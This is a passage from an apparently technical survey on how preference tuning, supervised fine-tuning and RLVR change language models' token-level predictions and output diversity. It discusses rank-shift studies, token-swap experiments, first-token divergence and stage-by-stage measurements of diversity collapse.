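The result also depends on which model wrote the text. When the tuned model writes the response, every prefix contains the choices it has already made. A reference policy might rarely begin an answer with "Thank you for asking!", but given those words, it may continue much as the tuned model does. The two models can therefore agree closely on such text even if they would write different responses from scratch.

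### Base models and their chat versions

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) developed the rank comparison in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. Llama-2-7b-chat, which had gone through both SFT and RLHF, answered 1,000 prompts by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The Llama-2 base model ranked 77.7 per cent of those tokens first and 92.2 per cent among its top three. Lin and colleagues called the positions of the remaining 7.8 per cent "shifted positions".

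The tokens at shifted positions were mostly stylistic words, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or parts of refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carried information, such as the name "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length in one answer, usually fell at unshifted positions. The differences also shrank as a response went on. Within about five tokens, the chat model's token ranked better than fifth on average in the base model's predictions, and by the end of responses the base model gave that token a probability close to 1.

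Supervised fine-tuning alone can produce this pattern. Lin and colleagues made the same comparison for Vicuna-7b and Mistral-Instruct, which had not gone through RLHF, and found similar tokens at the shifted positions. Roughly 5 to 8 per cent of positions shifted in each of the three pairs of models. Their study therefore describes the overall change from base model to assistant and cannot show what RLHF added.

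Much of any text is easy to predict, which also makes agreement of 92 per cent less impressive. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) compared larger base and chat models from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and OLMo families. On grade-school mathematics problems, Llama-2-70b usually agreed with its chat version when its top token had a high probability. When that probability was below 0.1, the two disagreed more than 90 per cent of the time. Only 11 per cent of positions had a top probability below 0.5, but these included over 80 per cent of the shifted positions.

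Combining these figures with Lin and colleagues' gives a rough idea of scale, although the models and prompts differed. If 5 to 8 per cent of all positions are shifted, and four fifths of those are among the 11 per cent where the base model was uncertain, then tuning shifts between a third and three fifths of the uncertain positions.

### Sparse changes in RLVR

The most detailed measurements come from RLVR. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied two models trained from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. One used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and a looser limit on how much each update can raise a token's probability. The other used SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe with tighter constraints. Each model wrote 32 responses to every problem in the AIME mathematics competition, and Meng and colleagues computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model at each token.

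The divergence was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 per cent for SimpleRL. Change can therefore be sparse without a penalty, though tighter constraints made it sparser. In a smaller model, a stricter limit on updates reduced the number of positions with a large divergence but increased the divergence at the most affected positions.

DAPO changed some predictions that the base model had made with confidence, whereas SimpleRL mainly changed predictions where the base model was uncertain. A token's identity was a poor guide to whether the prediction at its position had changed. "The" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, but most of its occurrences were where predictions had barely changed.

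When Meng and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning to train the same base model on example responses, many more positions had a high divergence, and the divergence stayed elevated throughout the response. So further training does not always produce sparse changes. The finding also suggests that supervised fine-tuning, rather than preference tuning, could account for much of the shift measured between base and chat models. But the sparsity seen in RLVR may not occur in preference tuning.

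Changes also became more concentrated as training went on. Meng and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter model through DAPO training, scoring each checkpoint on responses generated by the final one. Divergence rose throughout, but rose fastest at the positions that had already changed most.

### Swapping tokens between models

A position can change a great deal without affecting the outcome, so Meng and colleagues tested the effect of the changed positions directly. The base model wrote a response, and wherever the two models' divergence exceeded a threshold, a program drew the next token from the RLVR model instead. The base model then carried on from there. In the reverse test, the RLVR model wrote the response and the base model supplied the tokens at high-divergence positions. The counts below leave out swaps that happened to draw the same token:

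| Test | Writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens swapped | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | SimpleRL | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
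| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |

Replacing about 4 per cent of the base model's tokens was enough to match SimpleRL's accuracy on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, 13 swaps raised the base model's accuracy slightly above SimpleRL's. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps, so no single token was responsible, although the first few swaps had a measurable effect. In the reverse tests, the tokens that undid the gain were mostly sensible, and a reader might have thought them interchangeable with the tokens they replaced.

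The design partly guarantees this recovery. By the chain rule, the KL from the mixed responses to the RLVR model is the expected sum of the KLs at the positions where the base model chose the token. The base model chose tokens only where the two models nearly agreed, so enough swaps should bring the responses close to the RLVR model's. The informative result is the small number of swaps, though a small share of a long response can still be hundreds of tokens, as with DAPO's 280 swaps.

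Fei and colleagues' method avoids this circularity, because it chooses positions without consulting the model it tries to match. A large base model writes the response until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. A much smaller chat model then supplies one word, and the base model resumes. The small model also decides when to stop. It contributes about 10 per cent of the tokens. Average scores over 11 reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were:

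| Family | Large base model | Small chat model | Large chat model | Large base model with small model's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

The base model combined with the small chat model nearly matched or slightly beat the large chat model. On a task that involves giving the last letters of several words, the base model, Gemma-2-27b, scored 6.7 per cent alone and the small chat model 4.7 per cent, but together they scored 86 per cent. The base model evidently had the ability but needed help with how to begin and when to work step by step.

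The combined models matched the chat models' usefulness but did not share all their habits, so equal scores do not imply equal output distributions. The large Llama-2 and Gemma-2 chat models tended to answer "50 per cent" when asked whether a coin was heads up after a described series of flips. The combined models made this mistake much less often and scored 19 and 31 points higher, respectively. Like Lin and colleagues' study, the experiment does not isolate the effect of preference tuning.

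Meng and colleagues tried to exploit sparsity by giving more training weight to positions where the latest update had changed the distribution most. The average score on three mathematics tests rose from 42.5 to 45.1 per cent. But giving more weight to the positions that had changed least raised the score to 44.9 per cent, so this experiment does not show that favouring the most changed positions works better.

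### How unlikely the new tokens were

Meng and colleagues found that at high-divergence positions, the tuned model mostly promotes tokens that were already likely under the base model, rather than ones the base model would almost never have produced. Where the Jensen–Shannon divergence exceeded 0.1, the tuned model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 per cent for SimpleRL. In about 30 per cent of cases, the top token was the same and only its probability had changed. About 5 per cent of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

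These figures imply that, by Lin and colleagues' definition, at most about 3.4 per cent of DAPO's positions and 0.2 per cent of SimpleRL's were shifted. Both shares are below the 5 to 8 per cent found between base models and their chat versions, though this may be because mathematical text leaves fewer choices open. Meng and colleagues suggest that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may matter disproportionately, since they were more common in the stronger DAPO model.

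The training method can change this pattern. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLRT, a variant of GRPO that gives extra reinforcement to tokens in correct responses that the same model would have been less likely to choose if it had seen a solution. The paper compares tuned models with their base model on 30 mathematics problems that the base model had solved at most twice in eight attempts. At high-divergence positions, GRPO kept about 80 per cent of the base model's top candidates, while RLRT kept about 50 per cent of the top 20. RLRT was also more than ten times as likely as GRPO to promote a token with a base probability below one in a thousand.

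RLRT also changed far more positions than GRPO, and it solved more problems at every number of attempts from 1 to 256. Sparse reranking is therefore typical of common RLVR methods, but reinforcement learning can also raise the probability of tokens that were very unlikely under the base model, as RLRT did.

### The first token

Meng and colleagues found that the average divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose slightly near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses varied widely around this average.

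Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, found a much sharper peak at the first token. They trained two base models with RLVR, once on mathematics problems and once on instructions whose constraints a program can check, such as a required length or format. They compared each tuned model with its base model on three benchmarks. In all 12 combinations of base model, training task and benchmark, the first token had the highest average divergence. On AIME problems, its average divergence was 9.8 to 106.7 times the average for the interior of the response.

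Unlike Lin and Meng, Wei and colleagues scored text that the base model had written. The tuned models continued the base model's openings much as the base model would have, so the agreement on later tokens cannot come only from the base model predicting from the tuned model's text.

Across the tenth of positions with the highest divergence, the base model had ranked between 89 and 99 per cent of the new top tokens in its first three, in line with Meng and colleagues' results. The first token was an exception. These were the base model's median rank and average probability for the tuned model's favourite first token on AIME problems, with probabilities taken as shares of the 64 likeliest tokens:

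| Base model | RLVR task | Rank in base model | Probability in base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 6 | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Instructions | 14.5 | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 1 | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instructions | 18 | 0.4% |

Mathematics training favoured openings such as "Alright" and "To", which lead into step-by-step working. Instruction training favoured "Answer", which leads straight to a result. If a tuned model always opened with a token that had a probability of 0.4 per cent under the reference model, that token alone would add 5.5 nats to the KL divergence.

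Wei and colleagues then changed the openings without changing any weights. When they made the instruction-trained models begin with step-by-step working, the number of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose for both model families on two mathematics benchmarks. Making the base models begin with a direct answer lowered this number for Qwen3-8B-Base but not for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the direct-answer token suppressed step-by-step working when inserted at the start of the response, but not when inserted later. The experiments show that the opening affects what follows, but Wei and colleagues ran each training setup only once, so the size of the effect could vary between runs.

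### From a reference policy to its preference-tuned successor

There is less evidence on preference tuning alone. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared a DPO model with its reference model, estimating the KL at each position from 1,000 tokens sampled from the DPO model. The difference was greatest in the early tokens and shrank as the response went on. Others found the same pattern for RLVR and for complete chat models.

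Qi, Qiu and colleagues also tested two ways of mixing the models. In the first, the DPO model wrote a fixed number of opening tokens and the reference model wrote the rest. In the second, the DPO model supplied a token only where the KL divergence exceeded a threshold. They report that both methods gave a good balance between reward and distance from the reference model, as one would expect if most of DPO's effect came from a few early token choices.

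The preference data may explain part of this profile. Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut every response in a data set of 80,000 comparisons to its first 40 per cent. A reward model trained on the shortened pairs reached 76.4 per cent accuracy on a standard test, compared with 75.9 per cent for one trained on full responses. Keeping only the first quarter lowered accuracy to 69.9 per cent. With another data set, keeping the first half raised accuracy from 66.0 to 72.2 per cent. The openings of two responses are often enough to predict which response people will prefer, so a model can learn a lot from openings during training. Qi, Qiu and colleagues warn that a model trained on openings may score well without matching what people value in the whole response.

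Preference training can also work from a minority of tokens spread through the response. *ConfPO* (2025) modified SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, to train only on tokens selected using the model's own confidence. Training on these tokens, fewer than half of the total, outperformed training on all of them, whereas training on randomly selected tokens did worse. The selected tokens are useful for training, but they may not be the ones whose probabilities change most.

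None of these experiments counted shifted token positions between an SFT model and its DPO or RLHF successor, so there is no figure for preference tuning alone to compare with Lin and colleagues' 92.2 per cent.

### Why changes gather at the start

Under the reward-tilted target, the next-token distribution should change more at some positions than at others, because the target favours tokens that tend to lead to high-reward completions. The distribution can change a lot where the next token settles something that affects the reward. It stays the same where every likely token leads to equally good completions, as is usually the case halfway through a word.

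Suppose the reference policy opens with "Sure" 90 per cent of the time and "It depends" 10 per cent of the time. Responses that open with "It depends" earn one more unit of reward, whatever follows. At $\beta = 0.2$, the target policy opens with "It depends" 94 per cent of the time, and after either opening its token probabilities are the same as the reference policy's.

Refusals come close to this example. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions on 330 harmful requests. On answers that another model had written, the KL between each base model and its chat version was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. When Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote its own responses to the requests, 96.1 per cent of them began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

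The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When Qi, Panda and colleagues made it start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 per cent. The base model could already continue a refusal, so changing the opening was enough to produce most of the safe behaviour. They suggest that RLHF reinforces this shortcut because it trains only on responses the model samples. Once nearly all sampled responses to a prompt open the same way, almost none are left to train what follows a different opening.

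*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights. Autoregressive consistency is the paper's term for a model's tendency to continue in the direction a response has already taken. After the first few words of a refusal, for example, the model already assigns a high probability to the rest, so the later tokens produce only small gradients.

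A language model computes a score $z$ for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the token in the training response has score $z_y$ and probability $p_y$, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y.$$

The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 0.9 when the token's probability is 0.1, but only 0.01 when its probability is 0.99. SFT and DPO both train on sums of token log-probabilities, so in both methods the later positions, where the model is already confident, contribute little. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model is nearly certain of every token after some position, gradient descent barely changes its distributions after that position.

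The theorem depends on strong conditions. It limits the size of each update more tightly as the number of updates grows, so it covers only training that moves the weights a limited distance in total. It also assumes that the model is nearly certain of later tokens, which Lyu and colleagues' own measurements do not show. On 256 harmful requests with paired refusals and harmful answers, two Llama base models gave the next token an average probability of around 0.5 once a response was under way. At that average, the push on later tokens is still half its maximum, so confidence alone can explain a moderate concentration at the start, but not a first-token peak tens of times higher than the rest.

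Repetition may explain some of the difference between opening and later tokens. If thousands of training examples favour the same opening, their updates to it add up, whereas updates to later tokens partly cancel because those tokens vary between examples.

DPO changes tokens unevenly for another reason, which *TAB-PO* (2026) describes for structured outputs such as database records. If the preferred and dispreferred responses begin with the same tokens, those tokens have identical log ratios in both. The DPO loss subtracts one response's log ratios from the other's, so the shared opening cancels exactly and the update comes only from the first difference onwards. After that point, even identical words follow different prefixes and need not cancel. DPO therefore concentrates on the opening only when the paired responses open differently.

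*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a broader reason, arguing that early tokens receive stronger gradients because all later predictions depend on them. This is less convincing as an explanation of where distributions change, because the same weights produce predictions at every position, so a gradient that passes through early tokens can still alter later predictions.

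### Few changed tokens, many changed responses

These measurements support one sense of the local view. At most positions, a tuned model continues a given text much as its starting model would, and at the others it usually picks a token the starting model already ranked highly. The evidence is good for standard RLVR and for the step from base to chat model, but for preference tuning alone it rests mainly on Qi, Qiu and colleagues' KL profile.

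A few changed tokens can still produce very different responses. In the "It depends" example, the two models give identical next-token probabilities at 499 of the 500 positions in a response, and the KL is just under 2 nats. But the two response distributions share only 16 per cent of their probability. This overlap can never exceed the overlap between the first-token distributions, because responses with different first tokens are different responses.

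Lin and colleagues' figures also allow a large total change. In a 300-token response, a rate of 7.8 per cent gives about 23 shifted positions. The base model ranks the token at each of these positions below third, so it gives that token a probability of at most one quarter. If the chat model gave each of the 23 tokens a probability of one half, they alone would make the response at least 8 million times as likely under the chat model as under the base model, a log ratio of 16 nats. The other 92 per cent of positions could add more, since a token's probability can change without changing its rank.

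The swap experiments leave the question open. They show that the starting model can produce most of a better response if something else makes a few dozen choices for it, which favours the local view of abilities. But the model rarely makes all those choices by itself, since its accuracy without help was 8 per cent. A user who samples from both models sees this difference, even if the models make similar predictions when given the same text.

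How much the response distribution changes therefore depends heavily on how tuning shifts the probabilities at the few open choices. A tuned model that moves from a 60:40 split between two openings to 40:60 still gives both kinds of response. If it always uses one opening, it never produces the responses the reference policy would have written after the other, even if its predictions after that other opening have not changed.

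## How much variety is lost, and at which stage of training

If a user asks a chat model the same open-ended question ten times, the answers usually resemble one another far more than a base model's would. Researchers call this loss of variety "diversity collapse". Because a chat model has gone through several stages of training, the loss is evidence for the global view only to the extent that preference tuning caused it.

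### Ways to measure variety

Researchers usually draw 10 to 50 responses to the same prompt and compare them. The main measures are:

- Lexical diversity, which counts distinct words and short phrases. A common version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), corrects for the length of the responses.
- Semantic diversity, which uses a model such as Sentence-BERT to turn each response into a vector that represents its meaning. The score is the average distance between pairs of vectors, and it is zero if all the responses mean the same thing.
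- Logical diversity, which uses a classifier to judge whether statements from two responses contradict or imply each other. More contradictions give a higher score.
- The effective number of distinct outputs, which is the number of equally likely options that would be as varied as the actual responses. If option $i$ has probability $p_i$, one version is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where the sum is the chance that two independent responses match. The Vendi score extends the idea to responses that are similar but not identical.
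- The branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define the branching factor as

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H}{T}\right), \qquad H = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the response distribution and $T$ is the length of a response in tokens.

These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose model A answers a request for a holiday destination with "I would go to" and one of four equally likely places, for a total of six tokens. Model B always recommends Yosemite, but in one of ten equally likely wordings, each 20 tokens long.

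| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of wordings | 4 | 10 |
| Effective number of destinations | 4 | 1 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.39 | 2.30 |
| Branching factor | 1.26 | 1.12 |

Model B has more varied wording and higher entropy, but it always gives users the same advice. Its branching factor is lower because its responses are longer.

These measures reveal little about rare responses. A response with a probability of one in 1,000 is missing from 98 per cent of samples of 16 responses. The measures show how concentrated a model's usual responses are, but not whether the tuned model can still produce a rare one.

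### The gap between base and chat models

The total loss of variety from base model to chat model is large. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten responses to each open-ended user prompt in a set and grouped those with the same meaning. The ten responses formed an average of 8.13 groups for the Llama-3-8B base model and 2.58 for its chat version. The chat version's responses also scored much higher for quality, with an average reward of 7.62 compared with 1.28.

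Liu (2026) made a similar comparison in *The Alignment Tax* for Qwen3-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The base model's ten responses all fell into a single group for 1.0 per cent of questions, and the chat model's did for 28.5 per cent. Overall, the chat model's answers were 2.6 times less diverse. Such figures depend heavily on how responses are grouped. When Liu tested a chat model on all 790 questions, comparing word pairs put all the responses in a single group for 40 per cent of questions, and comparing embeddings did so for 79 per cent.

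Yang and colleagues found that Llama chat models typically had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. The gap was widest at the start of a response, where the branching factor could be 12 for a base model and 1.2 for its chat version. In both kinds of model, the branching factor tended to fall as a response went on. When Yang and colleagues replaced the earlier text with random tokens, it jumped and then fell again in both. The decline therefore comes largely from a model conditioning on its own text, while tuning lowers the overall level.

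They also repeated Fei and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3-70B, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly after a small chat model supplied a few words. They conclude that tuning steers a model towards narrow paths that the base model already has but seldom takes on its own.

None of these comparisons between base and chat models can show which stage removed the variety.

### RLHF and best-of-n from the same supervised model

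In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made the first controlled comparison of these stages. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further with PPO against a reward model, using a β of 0.05. They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the supervised model, using the same reward model to choose the outputs.

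Kirk and colleagues measured variety within a prompt by drawing 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model had much lower lexical and semantic diversity than the supervised model, but logical diversity did not differ meaningfully. The researchers then measured variety across prompts by taking one summary of each post. The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were slightly more alike than the supervised model's, a much smaller difference than within a prompt. This similarity suggests that the RLHF model had settled into a common style.

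Best-of-16 was about as varied across prompts as the supervised model, or more so, on the lexical and semantic measures, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the RLHF model's loss of variety across prompts. RLHF may have moved further from its starting distribution than best-of-16, which moves at most 1.84 nats from the distribution it samples. Kirk and colleagues did not report best-of-16's variety within a prompt, so we can't tell from their results whether the larger loss there comes from the reward or from reinforcement learning.

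Kirk and colleagues also varied the penalty weight β. Raising it reduced variety within a prompt and generally gave worse summaries, although they had expected that it might preserve variety. Under the reward-tilted target, a higher β should bring the policy closer to the supervised model. The trained policies evidently did not match their theoretical optima, so some of the loss of variety probably came from the training process.

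The summarisation result also held for models of several sizes in another family, OPT. But initial tests on general instructions showed no meaningful differences in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures work poorly on long responses, and RLHF models tend to write longer ones.

### Three training lines of Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* provides the most detailed stage-by-stage evidence. In it, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B: the base model, three checkpoints each from the Think and Instruct lines, and six "RL-Zero" models trained with RLVR directly from the base model. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value. For Think models, they removed the written reasoning and compared only the final answers.

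The table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Share of base diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines ended with similar diversity but lost it at different stages. Most of Think's loss happened during supervised fine-tuning, which used data from only two teacher models. Instruct's supervised data came from more varied sources, and DPO then removed much more.

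Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think line's supervised model, which had already lost 62 points. Training on the broader data restored 24 of them, so supervised training can restore variety as well as remove it. However, training the base model directly on Instruct's data might have produced a different level of variety.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO barely changes a collapsed model because the preferred and dispreferred responses both lie near the model's usual answer, so the updates are small. This explanation doesn't fit the Think line well, since other models wrote its preference pairs. Think may instead have had little variety left to lose. The two lines also used different preference data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting model.

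The RL-Zero models show that reinforcement learning need not cause a large loss of variety, but they learned from automatic checks rather than preferences. They may also have kept their variety partly because training changed them less. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K problems in one attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. In story writing, an LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred those of Think and Instruct more than 97 per cent of the time.

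The losses also vary widely between tasks. The Think line lost 78 per cent of the base model's semantic diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values. On GSM8K, RLVR reduced the Instruct line's diversity by 37 points, compared with an average of 5 across tasks.

Wording often became more varied while meaning became less varied, as with model B in the holiday example. On story prompts, the Think line's lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Logical diversity on these prompts stayed high, so the stories still differed in their specific claims. A researcher who reported only one of these measures could conclude that tuning had increased variety, reduced it or left it much the same, depending on the measure.

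Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer directly, without writing out their reasoning first. Accuracy fell on many tasks but semantic diversity barely changed, so the written reasoning did not cause the collapse in diversity.

### Removing errors and narrowing correct answers

Some of the lost variety was never useful. If a base model gives eight different wrong answers to a mathematics problem, a tuned model that stops giving them is less varied but better. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured the diversity of all responses and then of only the correct ones, on six tasks with answers that a program can check.

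Suppose the average distance between all responses falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and the average distance between correct ones falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The second fall is 60 per cent as large as the first, so this method attributes 60 per cent of the loss to narrowing among correct answers and the rest to the removal of errors. By this measure, genuine narrowing accounted for:

- 83 per cent of the loss on IFEval, which tests instructions such as format and length limits
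- 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics
- 38 per cent on MBPP, a set of short programming problems
- less than 10 per cent on HumanEval, another programming test.

The split covers all the training between the base model and the finished model, so it can't be attributed to preference tuning. The low figure for HumanEval may also depend on the measure, because sentence embeddings are not designed to detect different ways of writing a program.

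Less variety among a model's correct answers makes repeated sampling less useful. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model without its written reasoning were both about 49 per cent accurate, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse as the Think model's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the Think model's by 7.

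In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how many different good responses a user gets from a fixed number of attempts. They tested Llama models at different stages of training, drawing 32 responses to each of 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors, and two programs counted as different if they gave different outputs on the same inputs.

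On this measure, a model can become more useful for finding varied responses even as its good responses become more alike. Suppose a supervised model writes 10 valid programs in 32 attempts, 9 of them different, and a preference-tuned model writes 24, of which 15 are different. The share of valid programs that are different falls from 90 to 63 per cent, but the user gets 15 different programs instead of 9. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in code, where preference-tuned models had more duplicates among their valid programs but produced so many more valid ones that they scored higher overall.

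The evidence for preference tuning alone is weaker than this summary suggests. Models trained with reinforcement learning showed the largest gains over supervised models, but Shypula and colleagues took those models from the Tulu 3 family, whose final stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rather than preference tuning. DPO models scored significantly higher than supervised models on stories, but the difference on code was small and could have been due to chance. Even so, the results contradict the claim that preference tuning must leave users with fewer good options.

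### Models that are too varied

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures a model's variety against that of human responses rather than that of a base model, which is not necessarily the right standard. It compares the chance that two model responses match with the chance that two human responses match, and counts partial similarity for programs.

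Skobelev and colleagues found that, before further training, three of four instruction-tuned models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as people did on survey questions. On programming problems, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did. Supervised fine-tuning on human responses moved ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1. Supervised training therefore does not inevitably narrow a model's output. But they did not test preference tuning, which aims to favour better responses and has no human distribution to match.

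They also prove a bound that applies to any two distributions. If $C(P)$ is the chance that two independent responses from $P$ match, then

$$|C(P) - C(Q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}.$$

For a tuned model and its reference policy, the bound means that a KL of 0.01 nats can change the chance of a match by at most 0.1. At 1 nat or more, the bound adds no information, because a probability can't change by more than 1 anyway. The bound can therefore guarantee that variety survives only if the KL over the whole response is very small.

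Reinforcement learning can also reward variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that gives Qwen3-8B extra reward for responses that differ from the others, provided they meet a quality threshold. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with about 18 for the starting model, and its average score on general benchmarks rose by 10.3 points. However, the method varies a role number in the prompt, so the 40 shades don't come from a single response distribution. The result shows that a reward for variety, which ordinary preference tuning lacks, can avoid collapse.

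### How much of the loss belongs to preference tuning

Several groups have measured variety after both the supervised and the preference stage. Yang and colleagues did so for OLMo 2 and for models from RLHFlow, an open RLHF project, using story prompts. Liu did so for Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, using TruthfulQA. Together with the Olmo 3 results, they give six comparisons:

| Models | Measure | Supervised stage | Preference stage |
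|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | Semantic diversity, points of base | −62 | −4 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Semantic diversity, points of base | −38 | −23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Branching factor | −42.3% | −20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | Branching factor | −14.9% | −25.6% |
| RLHFlow | Branching factor | 4.05 to 2.35 | 2.35 to 2.17 |
| Zephyr | Token entropy (nats) | 1.175 to 1.055 | 1.055 to 0.776 |

The supervised stage removed more variety than preference tuning in four of the six cases, and less in the other two. Preference tuning's share of the combined loss ranges from about 6 per cent for Olmo 3 Think to 70 per cent for Zephyr. The measures and prompts differ between cases, so an average of these shares would mean little. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based tuning affect token-level and response-level variety differently,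 so the choice of measure may influence which stage appears to remove more.

In the RLHFlow models, DPO and PPO both lowered the branching factor to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new responses and updated its reference policy preserved more variety. Yang and colleagues suggest that the new responses exposed the model to neglected options. But PPO also learns from new responses and did not preserve as much variety, so the updated reference policy or some other difference in training may matter more.

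Liu attributes the collapse in Zephyr to DPO. The share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group rose from 0 to 1.5 per cent after supervised tuning and to 4.0 per cent after DPO. Those shares are far below Qwen3-14B's 28.5 per cent, so the Zephyr result can't establish what caused the collapse in Qwen. A Tulu 3 model had a share of only 0.5 per cent after DPO and RLVR, so DPO's effect depends on the model and the training recipe.

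The effect of the supervised stage also depends on its length and its data. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared checkpoints after different amounts of supervised training on mathematics. Moving from moderate to excessive training cut token entropy from 0.184 to 0.024, while single-attempt accuracy rose only from 15.2 to 15.8 per cent. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), models trained on more varied worked solutions still gave correct answers with more varied wording after identical reinforcement learning.

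The loss relative to the supervised model is what matters for the dispute between the local and global views. DPO removed about a tenth of the supervised model's semantic diversity in Olmo 3 Think and 37 per cent in Olmo 3 Instruct, and 26 per cent of its token entropy in Zephyr. In the RLHFlow models, preference tuning lowered the branching factor by only 8 per cent, but this reduction compounds with each token. If the branching factors before and after tuning stayed the same throughout a 500-token response, the effective number of responses would fall by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{17}$, although many of the lost responses might differ only in wording.

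In most of these models, supervised data therefore accounts for most of the measured loss, so comparisons between base and chat models overstate the effect of preference tuning. But preference tuning usually reduces variety further, and this reduction can be substantial when the supervised model still has variety to lose. Nearly all the stage-by-stage evidence concerns DPO on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The evidence on RLHF with PPO comes mainly from Kirk and colleagues' summarisation models and the single RLHFlow comparison, whose results differ on whether the additional loss is large or small.

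## Where the probability goes in direct preference optimisation

DPO usually narrows a model's output further, moving probability from some responses to others. Even the preferred responses often become less likely while the training loss improves, an effect that researchers call likelihood displacement.

### What the DPO loss leaves open

If the data compared every pair of possible responses and the network could fit those comparisons, DPO would reach the same reward-tilted target as RLHF. The comparisons would fix the odds between any two responses, and because probabilities sum to one, those odds would fix every probability. But data sets often have only one pair of responses per prompt. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log ratios, so each pair constrains that difference and leaves the rest of the distribution undetermined.

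Take the three responses from the earlier example, and suppose the only comparison prefers B to A. At β = 1, these policies have the following losses:

| Policy | A | B | C | Log ratio of B | Log ratio of A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| B gains from A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | +0.69 | −0.69 | 0.22 |
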